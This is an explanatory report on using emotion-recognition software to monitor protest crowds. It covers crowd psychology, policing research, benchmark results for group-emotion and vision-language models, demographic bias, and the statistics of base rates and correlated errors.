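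In three experiments with 141, 138 and 209 Americans, Goldenberg, LaFollette and colleagues found that the more Black faces a crowd contained, the more often participants called it emotional (*Judgment of crowds as emotional increases with the proportion of black faces*, 2025). The researchers used the faces of two Black and two White men, chosen because people called them emotional at the same intensity when they saw each face alone. Participants saw crowds of four, eight or twelve faces for a second and a half and judged whether each group was emotional or not. In the third experiment, they called crowds emotional most often when every face was Black. Response times suggested that participants gave an expression more weight when it appeared on a Black face, and that they mostly weren't leaning towards "emotional" from the start. The researchers devised this analysis only after collecting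 the data.

The difference in questions may explain part of the conflict, because "How angry is this crowd?" calls for a careful estimate, while "Is it emotional?" can be answered quickly. The timing of the studies may also matter. Goldenberg's team originally predicted that more Black faces would make a crowd look *less* emotional, based on a small pilot study run close to the protests over George Floyd's death. The pilot's result agrees with what Summerell and colleagues found at about the same time. If public events can shift how people see Black crowds, labels produced in one year could have the opposite racial bias from labels produced a few years later, which would make the bias difficult to correct.

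### Counting angry people instead of averaging them

Luo, Bartlett and Nicholls (2025), in *Stay calm in crowds*, tested how people judge the number of emotional faces in a crowd. Across four experiments, 584 participants viewed grids of thirty faces, each with a clear expression. In most conditions, they judged whether the grid held equal numbers of two kinds of face, such as angry and neutral. If people overcount angry faces, they should see the two kinds as equal when fewer than fifteen of the thirty faces are angry.

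People undercounted emotional faces among neutral ones, but by less than one face in a crowd of thirty. They judged the two kinds equally numerous when slightly more than 15 faces were emotional. With photographs shown for five seconds, the average was 15.14 for angry faces and 15.12 for happy ones. With simple drawings of angry faces, it was 15.32 after two seconds and 15.21 after five. In the fourth experiment, some participants had to say which kind was in the majority, and their average rose to 15.86.

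The third experiment mixed angry faces with happy ones. People overcounted the angry faces in photographs, with a balance point of 14.88, but not reliably in drawings. This result is less certain than the others. The researchers had planned for 50 people in each condition, but recruited up to 100 after finding a trend that was not statistically significant. Adding participants in this way makes a chance finding more likely.

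Luo and colleagues suspect that people look away from emotional faces to concentrate on counting, but they didn't track eye movements, so this is a guess. Their results don't refute amplification, because counting and averaging are different tasks, and Goldenberg's crowds contained few truly neutral faces. They do show that the direction of the error can depend on the observer's task. A spotter who reports how many people in a crowd look angry may err slightly low, while one who reports how angry the same crowd looks may err high. Developers who collect training labels also have to choose which of these questions to ask.

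### What a crowd's emotion could be

These experiments have a correct answer only because the researchers defined a crowd's emotion as the average of the emotions shown on its faces. An average can hide the information police most need. A thousand mildly irritated people could have the same average as a crowd of nine hundred contented people and a hundred furious ones, but only the second crowd might contain a group ready to attack the barriers.

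Another possibility is that a crowd's emotion is a state that people share and sustain together. Goldenberg, Garcia and colleagues (2020) argue in *Collective emotions* that when people experience emotions together, group-level processes appear to emerge that are hard to capture by studying individuals. They describe these in terms of quality, magnitude and how the emotion develops over time. A stadium crowd's reaction when the home team scores is a familiar example. Such a state is hard to measure because researchers can't question a crowd as a whole. They can ask its members, which again requires a rule for combining the answers, or watch what people do together, such as chanting or falling silent, but this conduct may not reveal a feeling.

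The oldest version of the shared-state view comes from the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued in the 1890s that people in a crowd lose their individual judgement and catch emotions from each other like a disease. If he was right, a crowd's anger starts inside it and spreads largely regardless of what anyone outside does, so it would make sense to detect the anger early and break up the crowd. Most crowd researchers now reject Le Bon's claim that crowds are irrational. Emotions may still pass from person to person, but his theory doesn't easily explain why crowds are so often selective about their targets, or why many people at an angry demonstration stay calm.

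A third view places the emotion in the relation between groups. Marchers may be angry at the police because officers have blocked the agreed route, and the anger may fade once the officers step aside. On this view, a camera would need to record the police as well as the marchers. *Initiation and Escalation of Collective Violence*, which draws on systematic observation of protests and football matches, similarly argues that violence always involves at least an actor and a target, so no one can understand it by watching only one side.

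### How policing can unite and anger a crowd

The social psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury developed this third view into the elaborated social identity model. A social identity is a person's sense of belonging to a group, such as a trade union or the supporters of a team. People usually arrive at a demonstration with several such identities. Some bring their children, some want to be arrested for the cause, and a few may want a fight, which most of the others would disapprove of.

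Conflict can start with how the police see a crowd. *Crowd action as intergroup process* (1998) describes officers who regard all crowds as potentially dangerous and, once conflict begins, everyone in the crowd as equally dangerous. Police tactics reinforce this view because an officer in a line of shields can hardly tell one part of the crowd from another, so the police charge, disperse or contain everybody.

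The police are now acting against people who had supported them and opposed violence. According to the research summarised in REF's *Changing crowd management practices through research on effects of crowd participation*, these people come to see action against the police as legitimate, and the divided crowd unites. Unity also gives people confidence that they can resist. Reicher, Stott and colleagues (2004), in *An integrated approach to crowd psychology and public order policing*, add that people who first opposed violence may side with the more aggressive members, which widens the conflict. The officers see a hostile crowd and may well conclude that they were right about it from the beginning.

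The disagreement with Le Bon therefore matters in practice, because the same rising anger score could call for opposite responses. If anger spreads like an infection, the score would be a reason to disperse the crowd quickly. If the anger comes from how the police are treating people, rapid dispersal could make things worse, and the commander might do better to pull some officers back.

The model can also explain changes in what a crowd does, which a mood label would miss. During the 2011 London riots, crowds shifted from fighting the police to looting, and *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"* used the model to examine how the crowd's norms and targets changed in the Haringey area. "Angry" might have described the crowd fairly at several points, but a commander couldn't have used that label to decide whether to protect a police station or a shopping street.

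British police have treated mood as something they can produce. *Police 'Atmotechnics'* examines their public order manuals from 1983 to 2016. The first manual borrowed heavily from colonial policing in Hong Kong. It recommended that officers beat their shields with truncheons to raise their own morale and show the crowd their strength. It recognised that officers might feel anything from "anxiety and fear to outright anger". It also suggested playing popular songs to get people singing. By 2016, specialist liaison officers were mingling with protesters to keep the mood calm and reporting to the control room on how people reacted to police tactics.

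Those liaison officers talk to people in the crowd and so learn some of what emotion recognition is meant to detect by camera. They can ask people why they are annoyed and ease the annoyance by explaining, for example, that the road will reopen in ten minutes. Commanders can also use the officers' reports to test how forceful a tactic the crowd will tolerate. Software could be used for either purpose, but it can't give people such explanations.

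### Evidence from a football tournament

Much of the support for the model comes from observation and interviews at particular events. Critics can reasonably object that police use force where they already expect trouble, in which case force and violence would occur together even if force didn't cause the violence. Studying only riots also creates a bias, because a researcher may find plenty of anger before a riot without learning how many equally angry crowds didn't riot.

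Researchers could get around the second problem at the 2004 European football championship in Portugal, because there was relatively little disorder. Stott, Adang and colleagues (2008), in *Tackling football hooliganism*, combined quantitative data from structured observations at the tournament with a questionnaire survey of fans. For a companion study, *Variability in the Collective Behaviour of England fans at Euro 2004*, researchers observed and interviewed England supporters before, during and after the tournament. They examined three incidents in the host cities that could have turned violent but didn't, in some cases because the fans policed themselves.

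The peaceful incidents are useful evidence because these supporters had a reputation for violence. A forecast based on who they were would have predicted violence wherever they gathered. Stott (2003), in *Police expectations and the control of English soccer fans at "Euro 2000"*, surveyed Belgian gendarmes about England fans at the tournament. The officers saw the fans as a fairly uniform threat, a view consistent with the use of relatively indiscriminate force.

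Nobody assigned police tactics to cities at random in either tournament, and the supporters who travelled in 2004 may have been calmer than those who travelled in 2000. The survey of gendarmes measured what they expected, which may differ from what they did. The studies do show that a crowd with a violent reputation can resolve a risky situation peacefully, which is harder to explain if a crowd's character or mood determines its conduct.

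British officials found the wider body of research persuasive. According to the University of Sussex, where Drury works, the chief inspector of constabulary's 2009 report *Adapting to Protest* cited work by Reicher, Stott and Drury, advised against disproportionate and indiscriminate force, and recommended more communication with crowds. Official approval does not confirm the research scientifically, but the advice is relevant to emotion recognition. A crowd's mood score does not distinguish between individuals, so acting on it could easily lead to the kind of policing the report warned against.

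### Whether anger predicts violence

Anger plays a large part in most protest, including peaceful protest. Researchers on collective action distinguish normative action, such as petitions and lawful marches, from non-normative action, such as violence, which breaks the rules of the wider society. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, tested which emotions went with each. Anger was strongly related to normative action, but weakly or not at all to non-normative action. Contempt predicted non-normative action and was either unrelated or negatively related to normative action. People who believed their group could achieve its aims were more inclined to normative action and less inclined to non-normative action.

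A plausible reason for this is that people who are angry with a government still expect something of it, so they march, shout and sign petitions, hoping it will change course. People who hold it in contempt may have given up on persuading it, and if they also think lawful protest is useless, they have less to lose by breaking the rules.

If this is right, software designed to detect anger is detecting the wrong emotion. Many systems use the six emotions that psychologists have studied most as labels, and contempt is not one of them. A system that outputs only "negative" can't distinguish contempt from anger. Even a reliable contempt detector would need to identify the target of the contempt, since marchers can despise an absent minister and get on well with the officers beside them.

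Later research has not always found the same division. In some studies, anger predicted both moderate and radical action, while contempt and disgust did not improve the prediction. Anger would then correlate with violence but give little warning of it, because it also brings people to lawful marches. Studies of this kind also rely on self-reports of anger about a particular injustice, whereas a camera over a square records facial expressions. Even when people are willing to break the rules, whether a crowd does so may depend on who else turns up, where the barriers are and how the police behave.

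### What protest photographs add

*Taken at Face Value* is valuable because it measured expressions during real protests. Its 37,558 faces came from 7,824 images, fewer than five per image on average, so the data mostly describe the people photographers could capture clearly. Photographers also tend to favor faces that show strong emotion.

For a developer, a link between emotion and protest size that changes direction from country to country is worse than a weak but consistent one. A weak signal can become useful with enough data, but if the link reverses between countries, a system tuned on protests in Chile could be systematically wrong in South Korea. The countries differ in how people show emotion, what they were protesting about and how dangerous it was to attend, and any of these differences might produce the reversal.

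The study did not measure violence, and the size of a protest is a poor measure of danger. A protest can grow because it is cheerful and safe enough for families, or shrink until only those prepared to fight remain. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people may look happy because many others have come. A study of whether anger precedes violence would also need a record of what the police did first.

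### How a forecast can produce the disorder it predicts

A forecast of disorder can affect a crowd if the police act on it. Suppose the software scores a crowd's mood as "negative" and the commander sends in officers with helmets and shields. People who had been chanting peacefully see no reason for the shields and take them as a threat. They press together, some push back, and someone throws a bottle. According to the social identity account, the police have helped to create a united and hostile crowd. The software's warning will still look correct in the incident log, because disorder followed it.

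An example with invented figures shows how misleading such a log could be. Suppose the software flags demonstrations at random, so that its output contains no information, and that 2 per cent of demonstrations turn violent when the police keep their distance, compared with 10 per cent when riot officers arrive early. If commanders send riot officers early to every flagged demonstration and keep the police at a distance from the rest, violence will be five times as common after an alarm. An honest analyst reading the records could conclude that the software works.

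A correct warning could also look false if a commander responds by sending liaison officers, who resolve the grievance, and no violence follows. People may describe both outcomes as successes, saying that the software predicted the violence when it occurs and that the police prevented it when it doesn't, so no event would count against the system. If developers later train the software on these records, the problem would get worse, because the software would learn to associate violence with whatever crowds the police had treated as dangerous.

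Some people come to fight, so the feedback problem doesn't mean that police cause all disorder or should ignore every warning. Reicher and colleagues want officers to control unlawful intentions as well as help people carry out lawful ones. How serious the problem is depends on how the police respond. Moving an ambulance closer is unlikely to anger anyone, but putting a cordon around three thousand people might.

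A fairer test would be to run the software at many demonstrations without showing its output to anyone who could act on it, while independent observers record what the police and the crowd do. The police would lose nothing, since they would work as they do now. But the results would apply only to the tactics used during the trial, because a crowd that stays peaceful beside officers in ordinary uniform might not stay peaceful in front of a line of officers with shields.

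## How group-emotion software works and how it scores on benchmarks

Developers test group-emotion software on photographs or short video clips that people have labelled, usually as positive, neutral or negative. Researchers call a shared collection of this kind a benchmark. Accuracy is the share of items to which the software gives the same label as people did. Published accuracies with three labels range from just over 50 per cent to almost 95 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences between benchmarks, so a police force can't judge a system by its accuracy without knowing what kind of pictures the developers tested it on.

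### From a photograph to a label

In *Incorporating Scene Context and Semantic Labels for Enhanced Group-level Emotion Recognition*, Qing Zhu and colleagues at Jiangsu University in China describe their system, which is fairly typical of recent designs. Like Tarasov and Savchenko's program, it finds the faces in a picture and turns each one into a list of numbers. It also makes similar lists for the objects it detects, such as a birthday cake, and for the whole scene.

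A calculation called attention sets how much each face counts. The program scores each face by comparing its numbers with the scene's, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100 per cent. The conversion exaggerates differences. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three faces become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then multiplies each face's numbers by its weight and adds up the results, so one face can dominate. The full version also compares the faces with one another and repeats the calculation for several levels of detail in the scene. The program learns how to set the weights during training, when it adjusts its calculations until its answers match the labels people gave to thousands of photographs.

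Further attention layers add information about the objects. The system also uses lists of words that the researchers got by asking ChatGPT for terms that convey positive, neutral or negative group emotion. The positive words include "joy", "unity" and "solidarity". This could cause errors at a strike, where picketers may feel solidarity and anger at the same time. The system then calculates a probability for each of the three labels and outputs the most probable one.

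### Photographs and the trouble with neutral groups

Zhu and colleagues tested their system on three collections of web photographs. The table shows what percentage of each kind of group the system labelled correctly.

| Benchmark | Photographs scored | Positive | Neutral | Negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAFF2 | 2,065 | 88.60 | 74.89 | 75.32 | 80.25 |
| GAFF3 | 4,346 | 93.64 | 68.35 | 78.64 | 81.42 |
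| GroupEmoW | 1,589 | 96.68 | 86.03 | 88.63 | 91.18 |

These scores are far higher than those from always answering "positive", which would be right for about 40 per cent of the GAFF3 photographs and 42 per cent of the GroupEmoW ones. The two GAFF scores may be slightly too high because they come from validation photographs, which developers normally use to choose between versions of a system. Researchers who did not enter the GAFF competitions use these photographs because the organisers gave the test labels only to competitors.

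The system did worst on neutral groups, mislabelling almost a third of them on GAFF3, partly because it took objects into account. A version that used only faces and scenes got 77.70 per cent of the neutral groups right, but adding objects reduced this to 68.35 per cent. Objects helped with positive and negative groups, so overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 81.33 to 81.42 per cent. A developer who wants the highest overall score would keep the objects, but a police force that mostly watches calm crowds would be better off without them.

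The type of error made on neutral groups also matters, because labelling a calm crowd negative could bring in the police. A stripped-down version of the system labelled 31 per cent of the neutral groups in GAFF2 as negative. The full version made fewer mistakes on neutral groups but was less accurate on negative ones, at 75 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the stripped-down version. Zhu and colleagues suggest that neutral groups are hard because they offer fewer emotional cues and the words for neutral emotion are ambiguous.

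Newer systems score somewhat higher. In *LG-GER*, Khan, Li and Tong (2026) reached 84.08 per cent on GAFF3, the best result reported for that benchmark. They also cite a rival system that reached 94.77 per cent on GroupEmoW. Their own software doesn't need separate face and object detectors. To train it, they used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, a vision-language model, to mark the revealing faces, gestures, objects and signs in each training photograph and rate how strongly each one suggested an emotion. Neutral groups were still the hardest to classify.

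One of their failures, which would worry a police commander, involved a photograph of a crowd with mixed expressions. A simpler version of the software correctly labelled the crowd neutral, but the full version gave heavy weight to one person near the centre, whose expression was ambiguously negative, and labelled the whole crowd negative. People make a similar mistake when they linger on the faces with the strongest expressions in a group.

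A single label can't always describe a group's emotion. In *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (2026), annotators watched three-person conversations and marked the moments when no single value fit the group. The paper's model made larger errors at those moments. The test covered only six conversations, between members of two groups. A large demonstration probably contains a wider variety of emotions than a three-person conversation.

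### Video clips of groups

Scores are much lower on video, which is what police cameras record. Kumar and colleagues took the 5,091 clips in GAViD from 321 YouTube videos. Their system, which combines the pictures, the sound and a written description of the scene, labelled 63.20 per cent of the test clips correctly, and 66.21 per cent after they retrained it on a larger share of the clips.

Annotators labelled 2,600 of the clips positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would be right for about 51 per cent of the whole collection, though the share may differ a little among the 1,046 test clips. The system scores about twelve percentage points above that baseline. Two general video-language models, Video-GPT and LLaVA-NeXT, scored only slightly above it, at 51.92 and 54.82 per cent.

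The people who labelled the clips agreed with each other much more often. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final data, two annotators gave a clip the same label roughly 83 per cent of the time. Disagreement among annotators therefore explains only part of the software's errors.

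GAViD's clips are also easier to analyze than street footage in some ways. Kumar and colleagues excluded clips in which the faces of all visible group members were not clearly detectable. All their filters together removed only 39 clips, which suggests that most of the source videos already showed people clearly. The same rule would exclude footage of a night-time march with masks and umbrellas, so the benchmark can't show how well the software would work on it.

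Only 56 of the clips show fear, compared with 884 for anger and 2,428 for happiness. If the researchers spread the fear clips evenly, about a dozen are in the test set, too few to measure accuracy on fear reliably. Software often does badly on rare emotions. In *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) tested a system on photographs of individual people in everyday settings. It scored 80 out of 100 for happiness and 10 for fear. An emotion's rarity itself lowers this score, but the gap still suggests that software may struggle to detect a frightened crowd before a crush.

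The GAViD paper forbids using the dataset for surveillance, profiling or automated decisions without human oversight, and says that models trained on it should stay in research or education. But it also lists "public safety monitoring" among the settings where the data could help. The clips carry a Creative Commons licence that normally allows any use with attribution, so a company might dispute whether the paper's restrictions bind it.

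### What counts as a correct answer

All these scores measure agreement with observers, whose judgements can differ widely from what people feel. The way researchers collect the labels can also inflate that agreement. For *GEMS* (Kataria, Madan and colleagues, 2025), annotators added labels for individual people to an existing collection of 4,183 group videos. To save work, they started from labels produced by emotion recognition software and corrected them where necessary. In a check of 100 videos, they had to correct the individual labels in 67.2 per cent of the frames. The software may have been wrong in even more frames, because people who start from a suggested label may leave a doubtful one unchanged.

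Giving software a description of the situation can also raise its score, even if the description includes no information about a person's feelings. Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, used videos of people learning the result of a game in which two players could either share or steal a pot of lottery tickets. Observers who knew the result watched the videos and rated how good or bad each player seemed to feel. Ratings by a version of GPT-4 correlated with the observers' at .20 when it was given only frames from the video, and at .58 when it was also given the result. The result may also have brought its ratings closer to the players' actual feelings, since winning usually feels better than losing, but the study didn't compare them with self-reports.

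People also use the situation to judge emotions. In *AffectReveal* (2026), annotators identified emotions in news and television images much more accurately when they knew what had happened. The researchers deliberately chose images that were insufficient or misleading on their own, so the benefit would be smaller for ordinary images. They also defined the correct answer by the person's reaction and role in the event. For a street camera, the equivalent information would be what has just happened in the crowd, such as a speaker telling a joke or an officer pushing someone over, and a commander who already knows that may not need the software.

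### Whether the scene gives the answer away

The GAFF photographs came from web searches for words such as "protest", "violence" and "festival". GroupEmoW came from searches for events such as funerals, birthdays, protests and weddings. People usually look happy at birthdays and sad at funerals, so software could score well by recognising the event and ignoring the people, which machine-learning researchers call a shortcut.

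Suppose a benchmark contains 100 photographs of protests, and observers have labelled 90 of them negative. Software that calls every protest negative would score 90 per cent on them, but it would be useless to a police commander, who already knows that the crowd is a protest and wants to know whether it is angrier than usual.

Developers reasonably argue that a scene can be evidence of emotion. Khan and colleagues point out that raised fists mean celebration beside a trophy and anger at a protest. *Graph Neural Networks for Image Understanding Based on Multiple Cues* (2019), the paper that introduced GroupEmoW, makes a stronger claim about a photograph of people posing for the camera, arguing that objects such as demonstration posters expose the group's "real emotion". But a poster is better evidence of what people are protesting about than of how they feel. Software that treats posters as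 a sign of negative emotion will tend to label protests negative because they are protests.

Researchers could test directly for shortcuts by erasing the people from each photograph and counting how often the software still gave the expected label. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues report such a test, and Kumar and colleagues don't report one for video. It is therefore unclear how much of the accuracy comes from shortcuts, though some of their other results are relevant.

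Kumar and colleagues trained a version of their system on sound and the written scene description, without the pictures. It still got 58.29 per cent of the test clips right, about five percentage points less than the full system. This suggests that faces and bodies added little to what the software could get from other sources. The result doesn't prove that the software relied on the setting, because the descriptions sometimes mention behaviour, such as a boss scolding an employee, and because an AI model wrote them after processing the video and the annotators who labelled the emotions checked them. Kataria and colleagues likewise conclude that group emotion depends more on context than on faces.

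Khan and colleagues trained their software on one collection and tested it on the other. Accuracy fell by only four or five points, to 88.23 per cent on GroupEmoW and 79.54 per cent on GAFF3. They take this as evidence that the software learned general patterns of emotion, and it does make it less likely that the software memorised the quirks of one collection. But both collections include photographs found by searching for protests, so a shortcut such as "protest means negative" would work equally well on either.

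Researchers have recognised the problem in photographs of single people and developed corrections. Abbas and colleagues warn that software can learn to associate a hospital with sadness and a playground with happiness, whatever the person in the picture is doing. They tried simplified versions of two published corrections, and neither improved the software's score, although the more elaborate originals did bring improvements. A lower score doesn't prove that a correction failed, because software that stops using a shortcut should lose points on a benchmark that rewards it.

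Developers could avoid the problem by building a benchmark entirely from protests, including cheerful, bored and furious ones. Recognising a protest would then not help the software choose a label. It would have to distinguish between protests, as it would when police use it.

### Vision-language models

A police force may not need specialised software, since it could send frames of footage to a general vision-language model and ask how the crowd feels. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models can compete with specialised emotion software if developers prompt or adapt them well. But the survey's seven types of recognition task do not include group emotion, and most of the evidence concerns one person at a time.

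Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on groups without extra training. Its accuracy was 84.7 per cent on GroupEmoW and 75.0 per cent on GAFF3, nine or ten points below the best specialised systems. It recognised nearly all the positive groups, but of the groups that observers considered neutral, it recognised only 64.0 per cent in GroupEmoW and 41.6 per cent in GAFF3.

In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested models on video clips of individual people. The best vision language model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 63 per cent right on clips showing seven emotions, narrowly beating two specialised systems that scored 61 and 62 per cent. On a harder set with eleven emotions, it scored 39 per cent, while the better specialised system scored 44 per cent.

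The models did worst on rare emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.60 for happiness and 0.09 for helplessness. Models tended to score lower on emotions whose names are less common in books, and they often mistook a rare emotion for a common one, such as disappointment for sadness. Contempt is one of the rare emotions, and Tausch and colleagues linked it more closely to rule-breaking protest than they did anger. The weakness on rare emotions may be fixable, since an open model did better on them after Agarwal and colleagues retrained it on equal numbers of clips for each emotion.

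The vision-language models also made little use of the order of events. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip, these models' scores hardly changed, while the specialised systems' scores fell by about 15 per cent. This would be a serious weakness in crowd monitoring, because a crowd that is calming down and one that is getting angrier could produce much the same frames in opposite order, and a model that ignores the order could not tell them apart.

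Models can also appear to fail because of how researchers prompt them. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The benchmark's creators had concluded that vision-language models were, on average, no better than random guessing. Their main prompt required a model to name exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to name 22 more. With a different prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from chance level to nearly the level of agreement between two experts.

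Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven smaller, openly available models a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion. They recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes" and ignored its written answer. For the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, the models' average agreement with an expert rose from 0.425 to 0.553, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. Anger was the exception, with the models averaging 0.458, slightly below the experts' 0.468.

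This is strong evidence against the claim that such models can't judge facial expressions, but weaker evidence that they could judge a crowd. Each portrait showed one face, and the portraits were artificial, so there was no real feeling for a model to detect. The improvement was also small on real photographs of posed expressions.

A newer model did not do clearly better than an older one on short videos of facial expressions. In *Chehre* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra chose the label that viewers most often gave in 42.7 per cent of 2,111 videos, compared with 43.5 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.6-Terra's reasoning was turned off, so it might have done better with it on. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so their results don't establish the limits of newer models, but they are a reason to test a new model before using it.

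### Race and gender

Emotion software can acquire racial bias from its training labels, because observers judge the same expressions differently on Black and White faces. Researchers can test for this bias by running comparable photographs of Black and White people through a program and comparing the results. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue did this with photographs of professional basketball players and two commercial services. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to White ones. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue allowed for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous.

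These results are several years old and concern single portraits, so they can't show how current software would label a mostly Black crowd. The direction of any bias is also hard to guess. In experiments by Summerell and colleagues, people overestimated anger more in single Black faces but less in Black crowds. Software trained on labels for individuals could therefore have a different bias from software trained on labels for groups.

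A more recent study, *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found little difference by gender. The researchers took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, changed only the person's gender, for example by replacing "man" with "woman", and asked six language models to choose from 26 emotions. Results for men and women differed clearly on one emotion with GPT-4o-mini, one with Mistral and two with LLaMA. The other three models, including GPT-5-mini, showed no clear differences.

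In total, the study found four differences in about 155 comparisons, fewer than the roughly eight that chance alone would produce at the usual statistical threshold. It therefore offers little evidence of gender bias in these models. But the models received only text, and a model that treats the words "man" and "woman" alike might still interpret men's and women's faces differently. Herbert and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which people watched the same infant reactions and tended to call them anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl. People who label training images could make the same mistake and pass it on to the software.

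The main group-emotion papers do not show whether the software makes more errors on some demographic groups than on others. Zhu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues break their results down by emotion but not by race or gender. Kumar and colleagues give the ethnic and gender make-up of the people in GAViD, but their results tables give accuracy only for all clips together. A system with 63 per cent accuracy overall could be wrong much more often about some groups. To find out, researchers would need to compare its errors on crowds of different ethnic and gender make-up, especially how often it labels a neutral crowd negative.

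## How often an emotion alarm would be right

The share of alarms that would be correct (the positive predictive value) depends on both the system's accuracy and the base rate of anger or violence, so a police force can't calculate it from benchmark accuracy alone. The calculations below use mostly invented figures, because researchers have rarely measured the real ones at demonstrations. The exception is the base rate of violence, for which several organisations have published counts.

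### One scowling person

Suppose that 2 per cent of the three thousand people at the demonstration are angry, that 30 per cent of angry people scowl, and that 5 per cent of everyone else does. The 30 per cent is in line with the laboratory studies, but the 5 per cent is a guess.

Sixty people are then angry, and 18 of them scowl. Among the other 2,940 people, 147 scowl because of the sun, a headache or concentration. A camera that detected every scowl perfectly would pick out 165 people, of whom 18, or about 11 per cent, are angry. It would also miss 42 of the 60 angry people. The general formula is:

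positive predictive value = (base rate × true rate) ÷ [(base rate × true rate) + (1 − base rate) × false rate]

For an alarm that treats scowling as a sign of anger, the true positive rate is the share of angry people who scowl, and the false positive rate is the share of other people who scowl. A sharper camera would not change how often either group scowls.

Two per cent may be too low an estimate of anger at a protest, since people often attend because they are angry. If 20 per cent of the crowd were angry, 60 per cent of the people scowling would be angry, and if half the crowd were angry, 86 per cent of them would be. But when half the crowd is angry, an officer has little reason to single someone out for anger.

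*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows how easily developers can overlook the effect of the base rate. The researchers tested a program that searched share-index prices for sudden moves caused by economic announcements, and checked its detections against the official calendar. In a set of dates that all had announcements, every detection was right. In a set where 82 per cent of dates had one, 91 per cent of detections were right, and in a set where only about 10 per cent did, 18 per cent were right. Someone who had tested the program only on the first two sets would have expected about 95 per cent on the third. A test on footage full of angry crowds could mislead a police force in the same way, because it would include few calm crowds for the software to mislabel.

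### The share of a crowd that is angry

A developer could reply that police don't need to know who is angry, only how many people are. This is a better argument than it may seem, because a count can be right even when most of the individual labels are wrong. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe a standard correction:

estimated share = (observed rate − false rate) ÷ (true rate − false rate)

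In the example, 165 of 3,000 people scowl, or 5.5 per cent. Subtracting the false rate of 5 per cent leaves 0.5, and dividing that by 25 (30 minus 5) gives 0.02, or 2 per cent, which is the correct share.

The correction works only if the true and false rates at the demonstration match those from testing. Suppose that nobody in the crowd is angry, but glare from a low sun raises the scowl rate of calm people from 5 to 7 per cent. The software still subtracts 5, so it estimates that 8 per cent of the crowd is angry, or 240 people out of 3,000. Each percentage point of error in the false rate adds four points to the estimate. If the link between anger and scowling were weaker, so that only 15 per cent of angry people scowled, the same glare would produce an estimate of 20 per cent.

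An operator would notice an error in the other direction more easily than a mistaken but plausible estimate of 8 per cent, because the estimate could turn negative. This could happen if the real false rate fell below the assumed one, perhaps because the cameras were in shade. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out this flaw in the medical version of the formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen method.

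Conditions can shift after testing, and González and colleagues give a change in camera lighting as an example. They tested six estimation methods on several kinds of shift, and none was robust enough to handle them all.

Medical researchers have run into this problem even with much better tests. An early coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, used a test with an estimated false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the scowl rate assumed here for calm people. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that one reanalysis put the share of residents with antibodies at between 0 and 2.1 per cent, so the positive results were compatible with nobody in the county having been infected.

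The two-point effect of glare is invented, but several known effects could shift a whole crowd's readings:

- **Image quality.** *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) lists uneven lighting, extreme head poses and low resolution among the conditions that make readings less reliable.
- **Camera height.** Kappas, Hess and colleagues note that a person's eyes and eyebrows look closer together from above, as they do in a frown. Street cameras usually look down on people.
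- **Head position.** In Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Is a downwards head tilt a cross-cultural signal of dominance?*, 84 per cent of 119 people in a Nicaraguan community chose a neutral face tilted down by ten degrees as more dominant than the same face held level. The study asked about dominance, which isn't anger, but the tilt makes the brows look lowered, as they are in a scowl.
- **Age.** The standard model tested in *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) mistook neutral faces for sad or angry ones more often as people's age increased. A calm march of pensioners could therefore look angrier than a calm march of students.

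### Why 400 faces can be worth only five

Averaging scores across a large crowd cancels only some of the errors made on individual faces. Suppose the software scores each face for anger from 0 to 100 and is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are independent, scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, and averaging 400 faces reduces the typical error to half a point. But if glare raises all the scores, it also raises the average, no matter how many sunlit faces are included.

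The correlation between the errors on any two faces, r, measures how much of the error they share. The effective number of independent readings from n faces is:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 400 faces and an illustrative r of 0.2, the effective number of independent readings is 400 ÷ 80.8, or about 5. The typical error of the average is then about 4.5 points, nine times what it would be if the errors were independent. Adding more faces hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 5 here. Even with r at 0.05, a crowd of any size would provide the equivalent of at most 20 independent readings.

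The formula also applies to panels of human judges. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that if twelve judges' biases are correlated at 0.9, the panel removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. The twelve judges' random errors still mostly cancel, so the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as one member. A crowd's anger score could likewise be steady from minute to minute and still be wrong, and an operator might mistake that steadiness for accuracy.

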